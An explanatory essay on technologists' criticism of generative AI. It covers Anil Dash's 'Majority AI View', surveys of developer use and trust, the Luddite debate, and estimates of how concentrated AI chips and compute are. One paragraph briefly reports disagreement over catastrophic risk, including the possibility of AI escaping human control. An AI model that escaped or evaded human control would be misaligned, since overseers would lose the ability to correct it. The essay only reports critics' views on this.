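# Technologists' criticism of generative AI: concentrated power, industry values and public demand

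## What do technologists who criticise generative AI object to?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known example. Most chatbots, and the tools that write code, run on a large language model, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. To build one, a company runs vast amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. The finished model writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. The most prominent makers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

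The term "AI" covers much more than generative AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) lists programs that calculate the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks that putting all these under one name is part of the sales pitch, because it suggests a single technology that can do everything. The critics discussed here object to generative AI and the companies behind it, but mostly not to protein research.

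These critics make or study digital technology for a living. They are engineers, AI researchers, founders, and writers who know the industry closely. Many of them use the tools they criticise. Anil Dash, whose October 2025 essay is the best short statement of the position, published instructions in July 2026 that help Claude and similar tools write better business documents.

### From Project Maven to 2026

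The criticism is older than ChatGPT, and much of it started inside Google.

- April 2018: Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to pull out of Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) soon had the higher figure. The signers also wanted a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google chose not to renew the contract.
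- December 2020: Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which she had written with Bender and others. Google had asked her to withdraw it, as Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, reported. Jeff Dean, who led AI at Google, told staff that the paper ignored recent research, according to VentureBeat. Gebru said that Google had fired her; Google maintains that she resigned, as MultiLingual's *Timnit Gebru and The Problem with Large Language Models* notes. More than 1,400 Google staff signed a protest letter, by the count of MIT Technology Review (2020). A year later Gebru founded an independent institute to counter the large companies' influence on AI research.
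- Late 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- 2024 and 2025: essays by technologists multiplied as the products spread. Dash's appeared in October 2025.
- Spring 2026: close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against a deal that lets the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, heard from one researcher at the company that the number had since reached about a thousand.
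- May 2026: Chad Whitacre, who had spent years trying to find money for open-source software, announced that he was leaving technology altogether and called AI "the last straw". The programmer Simon Willison, who collects such pieces on his weblog, admitted that at first he was not sure the letter was serious. It was.

### Anil Dash's "The Majority AI View"

Dash is an entrepreneur and long-time blogger who sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group. *The Majority AI View* (Dash, 2025) aims to report the views of people with technical jobs, rather than those of the billionaires whom the press treats as spokesmen for the industry.

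Dash writes that these engineers and product managers agree to an extraordinary degree. They find large language models useful, but they think companies hype the tools absurdly, force them on everyone and ignore valid criticism, which makes it hard to focus on the uses where the tools would add something. His evidence is his own conversations, in which "virtually 100%" of the tech experts he talks to feel this way.

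Dash gives two reasons why the public rarely hears this criticism. The first is that the press mostly repeats the stories of a few large companies. When it does report criticism, it tends to ask people outside the industry, although the first credible warnings came from insiders whose employers pushed them out. The second is that managers and workers keep quiet because they fear that showing anything less than enthusiasm will damage their careers, at a time when companies have laid off hundreds of thousands of technical staff. In Gazetteer SF's *'They've pickled each others' brains'*, an interview from early 2026, Dash put the layoffs since ChatGPT at more than half a million. If he is right about the fear, what employees post under their own names is poor evidence of what they believe, and an anonymous survey would be a better test.

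Dash then goes further, arguing that AI could respect creators' consent and environmental limits, and could exist outside the control of "a handful of giant companies". He says the public has got something worse because "authoritarian extremists" run the platforms that introduced it. A reader could accept the essay's earlier claims and reject these. Dash's "virtually 100%" refers only to the moderate view that AI is useful, over-hyped and forced on people. He gives no figure for how many of his contacts share his opinion of the people in charge.

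Dash does not think the technology is weak either. He told Gazetteer SF that one tool would eventually replace an entire team of software engineers, and that he would not advise a new student to make a career of programming.

He wants people to treat AI as a "normal technology". He takes the phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who introduced it in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a powerful general-purpose tool, like electricity or the internet, that people can and should keep under control, rather than as something like a separate species. They expect its effects on the economy to take decades, because products, organisations and laws change slowly even when the underlying models improve fast.

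Dash takes "normal" to mean "It's just tech", which is looser than what Narayanan and Kapoor mean. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explained that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compared the scale of the change to the industrial revolution and said that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. He holds to the framework unless there is some break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, dislikes the phrase "normal technology". *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) argues that it is still a story in which technology moves inevitably towards "progress", and that it draws attention away from who holds power.

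### Harsher and milder critics

Diehl and Hutchins are angrier than Dash's majority, and they start from different places.

The programmer Stephen Diehl argues in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected* that the industry has earned the public's distrust. Social media, cryptocurrencies, the metaverse and the gig economy all arrived with grand promises, and he thinks each did damage or failed. He also points to what he sees as signs of a financial bubble, and to the beliefs of some AI leaders that humanity should make way for artificial successors, that democracy gets in the way, and that exceptional people are above ordinary rules. He thinks there is a strong case that the harms of current AI outweigh its benefits, which might justify much stricter controls or even pauses. But he is impatient with critics who call the tools useless, because programmers plainly do use coding assistants, and he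 says that denying this weakens the rest of their criticism. He also complains that critics seldom propose concrete laws.

In *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too*, from August 2025, Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, calls generative AI a bubble but argues that the largest companies are behaving rationally. He reasons that one of them might build a machine that learns and reasons better than people, and that the others could not survive without one. Any of them could survive wasting $100 billion, particularly if their rivals had wasted as much. So they all spend, and the hype keeps shareholders patient. Hutchins also thought that language models had more or less stopped improving and could not produce new discoveries. Events in 2026 have made that part of the essay out of date, but his argument about spending does not depend on it, and if anything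 the incentive to spend grows as the models get better.

Molly White, a software engineer known for her criticism of cryptocurrencies, is one of the milder critics of the tools themselves. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, she describes testing them, with examples from April 2024. They caught real errors in her newsletter and wrote a short conversion script that worked without changes, but they also suggested plausible code that did nothing. She compared them to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern, a description that fits the models of 2024 much better than those of late 2026. She judged the benefits too small to justify the electricity used, the badly paid work of labelling training data, the use of people's work without consent and the loss of jobs. She also asked whether many of the tasks that AI does well, such as padding out emails that another AI will summarise, need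 doing at all.

### Three claims that evidence can test

Much of this is a matter of tone, or of opinions about particular people. What remains comes down to three claims about the world:

1. A few firms control the ability to build capable AI.
2. Money and the pursuit of power drive the technology more than public demand does.
3. The makers' values shape the products.

The first objection concerns concentration, the share of a resource or market held by its few largest holders. The resource that comes up most often is compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Hyperscalers, the companies with very large data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), own a great deal of it. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant by amassing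 so much data, infrastructure and money that they could edge out competitors or buy them, and ChatGPT reinforced that pattern. Hutchins similarly argues that a company without billions to train its own model is just a future subscriber to somebody else's.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, complicate the claim that a few firms control generative AI. Dash himself estimated in June 2026 that free and open models trail those of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, by about six months. He thinks this is good enough for most uses, so his strategy combines free interfaces, easy switching between suppliers, and small tools that communities run for themselves. The objection therefore depends on what the few firms are supposed to control, which could be the best models, the computing hardware, or the means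 by which most people reach any model.

The second claim contrasts two explanations of why a technology spreads: supply push, in which its makers promote it, and demand pull, in which people want it. Dash told Gazetteer SF that investors have learned to profit from companies that never make a profit themselves. His example is Uber, which had only lost money before it sold shares to the public but still made its early backers billions. He sees the same pattern in AI. Critics also point to bundling, where a company switches on an AI feature inside a product that people already use, and to AI mandates, where an employer requires staff to use the tools. The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Guys Have No Idea Just How Much People Hate Generative AI* objects to a novelty "we didn't ask for". But a great many people choose to use chatbots. One half of the claim can also be true without the other, since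 a company may want dominance and get it by selling something that people like.

The third claim holds only if the makers' values differ from other people's and that difference shows up in the product. Diehl's essay is mostly about the first condition. The journalist Nilay Patel comes closer to the second with his idea of "software brain", the habit of seeing the whole world as something to automate. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in post-war America and concluded that engineers constantly try to anticipate what the powerful want, because otherwise they could not practise their profession.

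This is in tension with Dash's essay. If nearly everyone who builds these systems disagrees with the people at the top, "the makers" could mean either the tech elite (founders, chief executives and major investors) or their employees, and the two groups may not want the same products. Noble would answer that the employees' private opinions make little difference.

### Objections that often come along with these

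The same critics raise other complaints, often in the same paragraph. It helps to keep these separate from the three claims, because each could be right or wrong whether or not those claims are true.

Some objections are separate from concentrated power, and copyright is the clearest example. Diehl and White both object that companies trained models on writers' and artists' work without permission or payment. A small cooperative could do the same, and a monopolist could license all the work it uses. Energy is a similar case, because breaking up the companies that own the data centres would not by itself reduce electricity use.

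Working programmers in particular object to the loss of craft and to bad output. In *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, written in early 2026, a programmer describes asking a model, step by step, for half a dozen similar parts of one web application. Each part made sense by itself, but the model had built each one a little differently, and the programmer felt increasingly dependent on it to change anything. Rewriting them all by hand took under an hour and left a tenth of the code. The programmer also worries that skills fade without practice, and that tools which succeed unpredictably are habit-forming in the way gambling is. These worries have little to do with who owns the model, but Whitacre linked the two. After three long days with a coding agent, he felt as if he had another "person" in his head, one that belonged to "a budding megacorp".

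The critics disagree most sharply about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI will escape human control or kill people on a vast scale. Hutchins dismissed talk of it as bluster for investors. Watters says that such talk exaggerates what AI can do and leaves people with no say in the matter, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay partly to oppose the worldview behind it. Others who have broken with the industry take the danger seriously. One researcher resigned from Anthropic in 2026, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

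## Do most people who work in technology agree with the critics?

Dash's "virtually 100%" covers only the experts he talks to, but he uses the title of his essay to claim majority support for the view that AI is useful, over-hyped and forced on people. He also says very few technical workers believe the story the industry's "tycoons" tell.

Dash's conversations can't settle whether most technology workers agree with him, because he did not pick the people at random. People who share his outlook are more likely to know him, bring the subject up and speak frankly, while people who disagree may just nod. If half of all technical workers held his view, they would have to be about twenty times as likely as the other half to end up in a conversation with him for 95% of his conversations to be with people who agree. If 80% held it, they would have to be only about five times as likely. So his experience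 is decent evidence that the view is common, but poor evidence that it is nearly universal.

His point about fear could mean that most people in technology are sceptics who keep quiet. If only enthusiasts post about AI under their own names, readers will assume that everyone is enthusiastic, and each quiet sceptic will feel alone. But people with no strong opinion are quiet too, so the number of hidden sceptics has to be estimated from anonymous surveys.

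The surveys are hard to compare because they cover different things. A developer can use a coding agent all day, check every line because it makes mistakes, miss writing code by hand, and think the company behind the agent has too much power. Using a tool, trusting its output, enjoying the work and approving of the industry are separate matters, and Dash's view concerns at least three of them.

### Using the tools

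There is little doubt that AI tools are widely used in technology work. The longest series of data comes from the survey that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has run every year since 2011. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The latest survey, published in October 2026, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by the training firm Ardan Labs, reports that 83% used at least one AI tool at work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them daily.

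These figures need some care. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part, and that Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The question also changed in 2026, from asking about AI in the "development process" to asking about AI in a person's role at work, with a list of kinds of tool to tick. This change may explain some of the rise from 79% to 83%.

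The sample has also shrunk, from more than 49,000 responses in 2025. Developers who get their answers from a chatbot have less reason to visit Stack Overflow, so those who dropped out may be keener on AI than those who stayed. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that a technology company's survey overstates support for AI.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Cal Newport describes an early 2026 survey of more than 300 software developers, most of whom had moved from writing their own code to instructing AI agents. Newport is a computer scientist whose books recommend long stretches of undistracted concentration, and at least some of the developers who sent him their stories were his readers. Such readers would probably be slower than average to hand their work over to AI, which makes the result more striking.

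While trying to measure how much AI speeds up developers, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that developers had become attached to using it. The study required them to do some tasks without AI, and in February METR (2026) reported a significant increase in developers who refused to take part because they did not want to work that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to join, but it gave the refusals over AI as its main reason for doubting its estimate of the speedup.

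None of this shows what developers think of the companies. People can depend on a product and resent whoever makes it.

### Liking the tools and trusting the output

Stack Overflow also asks how favourably people view using AI tools in their work. The share with a favourable view was 77% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, according to the *2024 Developer Survey* (Stack Overflow, 2024). It fell to 60% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, 2025) and was 62% in 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). The unfavourable share rose from 6% in 2024 to 20% in 2025 and 22% in 2026.

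Enthusiasm has roughly levelled off since a sharp drop in 2025, when use rose by 17 points. The one notable change in 2026 is that the "very favourable" group grew from 23% to 32%. Part of this may be due to wording, because Stack Overflow renamed the next answer down from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which some people may have found too lukewarm. Also, only 14,428 people answered, down from 45,873 two years earlier.

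Stack Overflow's 2026 trust figure is not directly comparable with earlier ones because the company replaced the question. *Your developers need smarter AI tools* reports that about 42% of respondents trusted the accuracy of AI output in 2024 and 31% did not. A year later 33% trusted it and 46% did not. For 2026 the company announced that trust had risen to 87%, but the new question offers a list of conditions, and the most popular answer, with 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". A careful engineer could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and this answer in 2026 without changing their mind.

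In 2026, only 6.6% of respondents said they trust AI for many tasks, including important work decisions, and 12.3% said they don't trust it for most tasks. About 81% gave answers in between, trusting it if they can check it, for low-risk work, or for many tasks but not important decisions. This is close to the moderate part of Dash's view, that the tools are useful and that people should not believe everything their makers say about them.

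Trust in AI also varies widely by country, so a claim based on one American's acquaintances may not hold elsewhere. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 56% of developers in India trusted AI output at least somewhat, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany.

### Enjoying the work

Only 22% of developers in the 2026 Stack Overflow survey were happy at work, while 33% were not happy and 45% described themselves as "complacent". The question covered the whole job, including pay, layoffs and bad managers, so the results can't show how much of the unhappiness comes from AI.

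A survey from July 2026 gets closer to an answer. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) asked technology workers, including product managers, designers, researchers and founders, how working with AI had changed the way they saw themselves as professionals. About 49% felt "amplified", able to do more and better work. Another 27% thought their role was changing in a way that was neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and 19% felt destabilised or diminished.

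Segal and Rachitsky also asked people to tick every emotion that AI at work made them feel, and 77% ticked at least one positive and one negative emotion. Enjoyment of the job held up, and 43% said they enjoyed their work very much or extremely, while 21% enjoyed it only slightly or not at all. But the share with significant burnout rose from 45% to 56% in a year. Segal and Rachitsky explain that enjoyment is about the work itself and burnout is about its pace, so both can be high at once.

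Rachitsky's readers probably lean towards enthusiasm for AI, since the newsletter is popular with product managers and its top subscription comes with a free year of more than a dozen AI products. Even so, when Segal and Rachitsky grouped respondents by their pattern of emotions, 12% fell into a cluster in which everyone had ticked "resentful—I feel pressured to use AI". This is the only figure in these surveys that bears directly on Dash's complaint about force. It is far short of a majority, although people outside the cluster may also have ticked that box.

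To find out what bothers engineers about AI, as opposed to how many it bothers, interviews are more useful. Daniel Russo (2026), in *Out of Place in My Own Work*, interviewed 21 software engineers in different roles and organisations and sorted what they told him into themes. He calls the result "AI-induced displacement". He does not mean that they lost their jobs. He means that the tools unsettle an engineer's sense of craft, identity and belonging to a profession. He found six kinds:

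- Engineers have to justify adopting solutions that an AI came up with.
- Their professional identity shifts.
- The tools come into tension with their ethical and professional standards.
- The tools break up their concentration and sense of flow.
- Recognition and collaboration within teams change.
- The work loses some of its intrinsic meaning, and engineers doubt that they can sustain it over a whole career.

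A reader's story under Newport's essay illustrates how several of these can occur together. The reader, who had moved from managing engineers back to being one, used Claude to fix a nasty bug and spent days reviewing the result. Colleagues approved the code easily. A week later, the engineer could barely explain the fix to a manager: "I simply didn't understand 'my' work!" Although the fix was good, the engineer went back to coding by hand.

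Russo's list of 21 people can't show how common any of these experiences is. Newport's later evidence has the same weakness. His essay centres on a senior engineer in Silicon Valley who thought Claude Code was wonderful in January. Features the tool had written then crashed the company's product twice, and the engineer's boss threatened to fire the engineer if it happened again. Newport says he increasingly hears similar things from others in the industry, which is the same kind of evidence as Dash's. The replies to his essay are mixed. One developer who had sent him an enthusiastic report now calls that "the honeymoon phase", after the agent's changes to complicated reinsurance software kept going wrong. Another has built several products from scratch with Claude Code, some of which bring in real revenue, and is having a lot of fun. Several of the satisfied developers were working on new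 projects, and the problems seem to be concentrated in old, messy code.

Seniority probably matters as well. Srinivasa Desikan, a researcher who used to work in the industry, argues in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires* (2026) that the best-known accounts of AI coding come from the top of the profession. An independent veteran like Simon Willison can run four agents at once and choose his own hours, though even he is worn out by about eleven in the morning. A junior engineer in San Francisco told a newspaper that he had become "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing on his manager's instructions. If Dash mostly talks to established people, his sample is skewed in the same way, and it isn't clear whether that makes agreement with the critics look higher or lower than it is.

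### Approving of the industry

Here the evidence is thinnest, and this is the part that the critics care about most.

The closest thing to a proper poll is a joint survey of 1,039 active GitHub users in the United States by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. *Developers want more sustainable AI* (Doerrfeld, 2026) reported in September that 71% were concerned about the environmental impact of AI systems, and 63% believed that AI contributes a great deal or a moderate amount to climate change. About 70% wanted technology companies and employers to do more about environmental impact. One respondent expressed a view similar to Dash's: "I don't care about frontier models. I care about local AI."

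This shows that a majority of these developers agree with one criticism of the industry, about energy, though 63% of the same respondents said that their own coding had only a small environmental effect. It doesn't show that they think a few firms have too much control or force AI on people.

Segal and Rachitsky also asked people to describe the state of the technology industry in one sentence. Of the roughly 70% who answered, about three in ten wrote about chaos, uncertainty or constant change. Only 12% mentioned hype or a bubble. This is a crude test, since someone can believe AI is over-hyped but think layoffs are bigger news. But if nearly everyone in technology felt as strongly about hype as Dash's friends do, more of them would presumably have mentioned it.

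| Source | Using the tools | Trusting the output | Enjoying the work | Approving of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Job satisfaction in general | No |
| Newport | Yes | Anecdotes | Anecdotes | No |
| METR | Yes, from behaviour | No | No | No |
| Segal and Rachitsky | Whether AI helps | No | Yes | One open question |
| Russo | No | How engineers justify AI's solutions | Yes | Ethical tensions only |
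| GitHub and Yale, in Doerrfeld | No | No | No | Environment only |

None of these surveys asked whether people agreed with Dash's view. They show that most developers use AI, most like using it, and very few trust it unconditionally. "Virtually 100%" is almost certainly too high for the industry as a whole, because more than a fifth of Stack Overflow's respondents view even using the tools unfavourably, which is a harsher view than his. Most people in the industry probably hold the moderate view that AI is useful but oversold. There is no good evidence on whether a majority also shares the critics' opinion of the people in charge.

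### Do software engineers have any right to complain?

Some people in the industry think it hardly matters how many engineers object, because engineers are the wrong people to object. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, made this argument in October in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI* (2026). The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and some critics of AI see them as heroes.

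Goedecke argues that commercial software is valuable because it does work that a company would otherwise pay a person to do. In his view, software engineers have therefore spent their careers automating other people's jobs, including those of typists, typesetters, travel agents and record-shop staff. They profited from this and rarely objected, so if they object only now that their own jobs are being automated, he argues, they are not acting on principle. He compares engineers to the smiths and mechanics who built the power looms, rather than to the Luddite weavers.

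Goedecke adds that about forty years after the Luddites, better manufacturing methods let employers replace skilled mechanics with labourers and boys. The mechanics fought back, but in 1852, after four months, their money ran out and they returned to work. The Times compared their complaint to that of the handloom weavers. Goedecke thinks the mechanics lost partly because of their reputation as hypocrites.

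The argument does apply to any engineer whose only objection is that programming is a skilled craft and machines should not take it over. It is fair to ask why that engineer did not object when machines took over typesetting.

The argument applies to fewer people than the title suggests, though, and Goedecke conceded much of this after readers responded. He agreed that some software does work no human could do. He exempted anyone who has not personally profited from automation, which might cover many junior engineers. He also accepted that people can oppose AI for reasons other than a dislike of automation, as most of the objections in the previous section do. Dash, for example, objects to hype, force and control. He expects AI to replace whole teams of programmers, but he doesn't call for anyone to stop it.

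Hypocritical critics may lose the right to scold others, but that doesn't make their claims false. If five companies control the supply of computing power, that is true even when a well-paid programmer points it out. Goedecke also says little about the terms on which a technology is introduced. An engineer could reasonably think that spreadsheets were good for society, because bookkeepers found other work and any firm could buy the software, but that generative AI is being introduced on worse terms.

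The survey evidence gives some support to this reading, because respondents worried more about who benefits from AI than about losing their jobs to it. Only 22% of Segal and Rachitsky's respondents worried about losing their job to AI, while 51% worried that employers would expect them to do more for the same pay and 46% feared getting stuck at an unsustainable pace.

Defenders of the Luddites say that this was the original complaint too. *We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes them as skilled craftsmen who were not afraid of machines but objected to business owners using them, with the state's backing, to extract wealth and concentrate power over the craftsmen's livelihoods. The commentary draws on *Blood in the Machine*, a history by the journalist Brian Merchant, who argues that the Luddites were fighting "the enclosure of their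 future" and had no objection to technology itself. If that is right, a software engineer can consistently be a Luddite, building machines for a living while objecting when a few owners set all the terms.

This defence separates the machine from its owner too cleanly. A weaver who loses his trade to a loom owned by a cooperative has still lost his trade, and fairer control would help distribute the gains but would not bring the old job back. Goedecke also disputes the history, arguing that the Luddites were partly defending an idealised past against unskilled immigrants and women, though he grants that they had such remarkable public support that hardly anyone informed on their leaders.

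The comparison with present-day engineers is also loose. The Brookings piece addresses journalists, academics, policymakers and educators, and it bases its case on workers who had little power, whereas many software engineers have savings, shares in their employer and, at least until recently, their pick of jobs. Judging whether today's companies have too much control requires evidence about those companies, however well we understand what the Luddites wanted in 1812.

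Graham Lee, a software engineer with a long-running blog, stands somewhere between the two sides. In October 2026 he went through the common reasons for disliking AI coding and linked to answers that he or others had already given. Readers complained that he was dismissing the objections without offering a thesis of his own. Lee (2026) offered one, mostly about himself, a month later in *On taking developments in software engineering personally*.

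Lee had built his career on Objective-C, the language in which programmers once wrote most iPhone apps. In 2014 Apple introduced a replacement, Swift, and he felt it had suddenly taken away the basis of his career. He was also dealing with burnout, personal upheaval and depression. He stopped working for a year, then took jobs well away from his old field. He had nothing to do with Apple developers for four years and took eight to get comfortable with Swift. He calls this a long and unhealthy reaction to a technical change, and he thinks people who now refuse all AI are reacting the same way.

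At first he disliked language models too. He objected to the companies' cavalier approach to copyright, the early models wrote bad software, and he thought a model could only generate code, not understand software engineering. This time he stayed and asked how he could use what he knew. Unlike Goedecke, he doesn't think angry engineers are hypocrites. He thinks they are frightened of losing something they are good at, as he was, and that walking away would hurt them more than anyone else.

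This is humane and probably sound advice for an individual, but it is an incomplete answer to the critics, because a person can take a change personally and also be right about it. In his own example, Objective-C programmers were upset partly because they were attached to their skills, but a single company had also decided which language they would all have to learn next.

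## How concentrated is the ability to build advanced AI?

The critics' first claim, that a few firms control the ability to build capable AI, is the easiest of the three to check because much of it is a matter of counting. Building an AI product involves designing chips, manufacturing them, filling data centres with them, using those data centres to train a model, and putting the model in a product. How concentrated the industry looks depends heavily on which step one measures. Critics talk most about who owns the data centres, but chip manufacturing is far more concentrated.

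### Designing and making the chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped computing power equal to 2.96 million of its H100 chips, or 65.5% of the total for the five leading designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD (226,000), Amazon (221,000) and the Chinese company Huawei (132,000). Analysts use the H100 as a unit because it was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. They divide the theoretical number of simple operations a chip can do per second by the H100's number. Google's seventh-generation chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s.

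Google and Amazon have mostly put their chips in their own data centres. Excluding those two companies, Nvidia's share was about 89%, so a company that wanted to buy chips outright had few alternatives. This is starting to change. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of Google's chips in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts shipments of Google's chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the second quarter's total. Nvidia has been growing too, so its current share could be higher or lower than 65%.

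Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon do not manufacture their most advanced chips. They depend on TSMC, a Taiwanese company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking. Other sources give TSMC a lower share because they count all contract chipmaking, including older and simpler chips. By that measure, TSMC's share was 72.5% in the second quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and Counterpoint Research estimated 75% for the third quarter. Samsung was second with 6.4%.

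An AI chip also needs very fast memory, which a factory has to join to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Three companies make the memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and TSMC does the packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of the packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and still took 80–85% after TSMC expanded. By the second half of 2025, the four companies were also buying nearly all the memory, and its makers had effectively sold out. The four used only about 11% of the capacity for making advanced processors, which phones and PCs also need. A newcomer with a good chip design would therefore have had more trouble getting memory than processors.

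TSMC's position doesn't fit the critics' account very well. It could stall the whole industry, but it sells to competing companies and doesn't decide what chatbots say or whose phones they appear on.

### Who owns the computing power?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, equivalent to 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and nearly 4 million of that came from chips it had designed itself. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

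There is no public register of AI chips, so these figures come from indirect evidence. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips exist. Manufacturers rarely publish this number, so its researchers divide the revenue from chip sales by average prices, which they get from analysts and the press. For most of these sales estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom.

The researchers then work out who bought the chips. They assign Google's own chips to Google, Amazon's to Amazon and Huawei's to China. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia sells to many customers, often through companies that assemble servers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each of these customers' shares, such as about 21% of total data-centre revenue for Microsoft.

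The researchers check the analysts' figures against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. The figures for 2025 implied that Meta was spending a falling share of its budget on Nvidia's chips during a building boom, which seemed wrong, so the researchers raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales from 11% to about 13%. They also add 3–6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts, because big customers pay less per chip. They then run a simulation that draws many combinations of plausible values, and publish the middle result.

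This is careful work, but some things are missing from it or only roughly counted:

- About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to owners that nobody has listed fully. Many are probably smaller cloud companies.
- Microsoft and Meta also design some chips of their own, which Epoch AI leaves out. This makes the hyperscalers' share slightly too low.
- Some data centres have several owners, such as a technology company and outside investors, and the estimates usually credit the technology company.
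- The estimates count most chips when the seller books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on.
- Smugglers took somewhere between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Since most seem to have gone through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies, this raises China's share but makes little difference to the 71%.

Epoch AI has also published lower figures. A post in its newsletter put the share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%, and Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported "more than 60%" in April. The difference comes mostly from counting Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once as Oracle's and again under "Other". When Epoch AI (2026) corrected this on 15 April, the world total fell by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The hyperscalers' 14.2 million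 is 68% of the old total of 21 million but 71% of the corrected 20 million, so the correction is big enough to explain the gap.

The 71% figure is almost a year old, and the share may not have kept rising. Nvidia reported that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026.

### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so they would barely appear in figures on chip ownership. OpenAI has mainly rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, while Anthropic has mainly rented from Amazon and Google.

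Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI was using 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The world had bought about 20 million by then, but not all were running. If a chip takes three months to install, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%.

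Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a fuller set of estimates in September. I calculated the last column here by dividing those estimates by 16 million.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of working compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
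| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the working total. Epoch AI's May article had also concluded that they were probably using less than half. That conclusion depends on how fast companies install chips. If installation were slower and the working total were only 12 million, the five's share would be 51%. But CoreWeave was getting new chips running within weeks by late 2025, so the faster assumption looks more plausible.

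The figures for individual companies are less certain than the total. Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between their AI labs and the rest of the company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure for Anthropic rests largely on OpenAI's estimate of its capacity in a memo to investors. OpenAI had an interest in looking bigger than its rival, so the researchers widened the range.

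Much of the remaining compute has little to do with chatbots. Meta uses a large number of chips to choose which posts and adverts people see, and Google does something similar. Smaller AI developers and other cloud customers use some of the rest.

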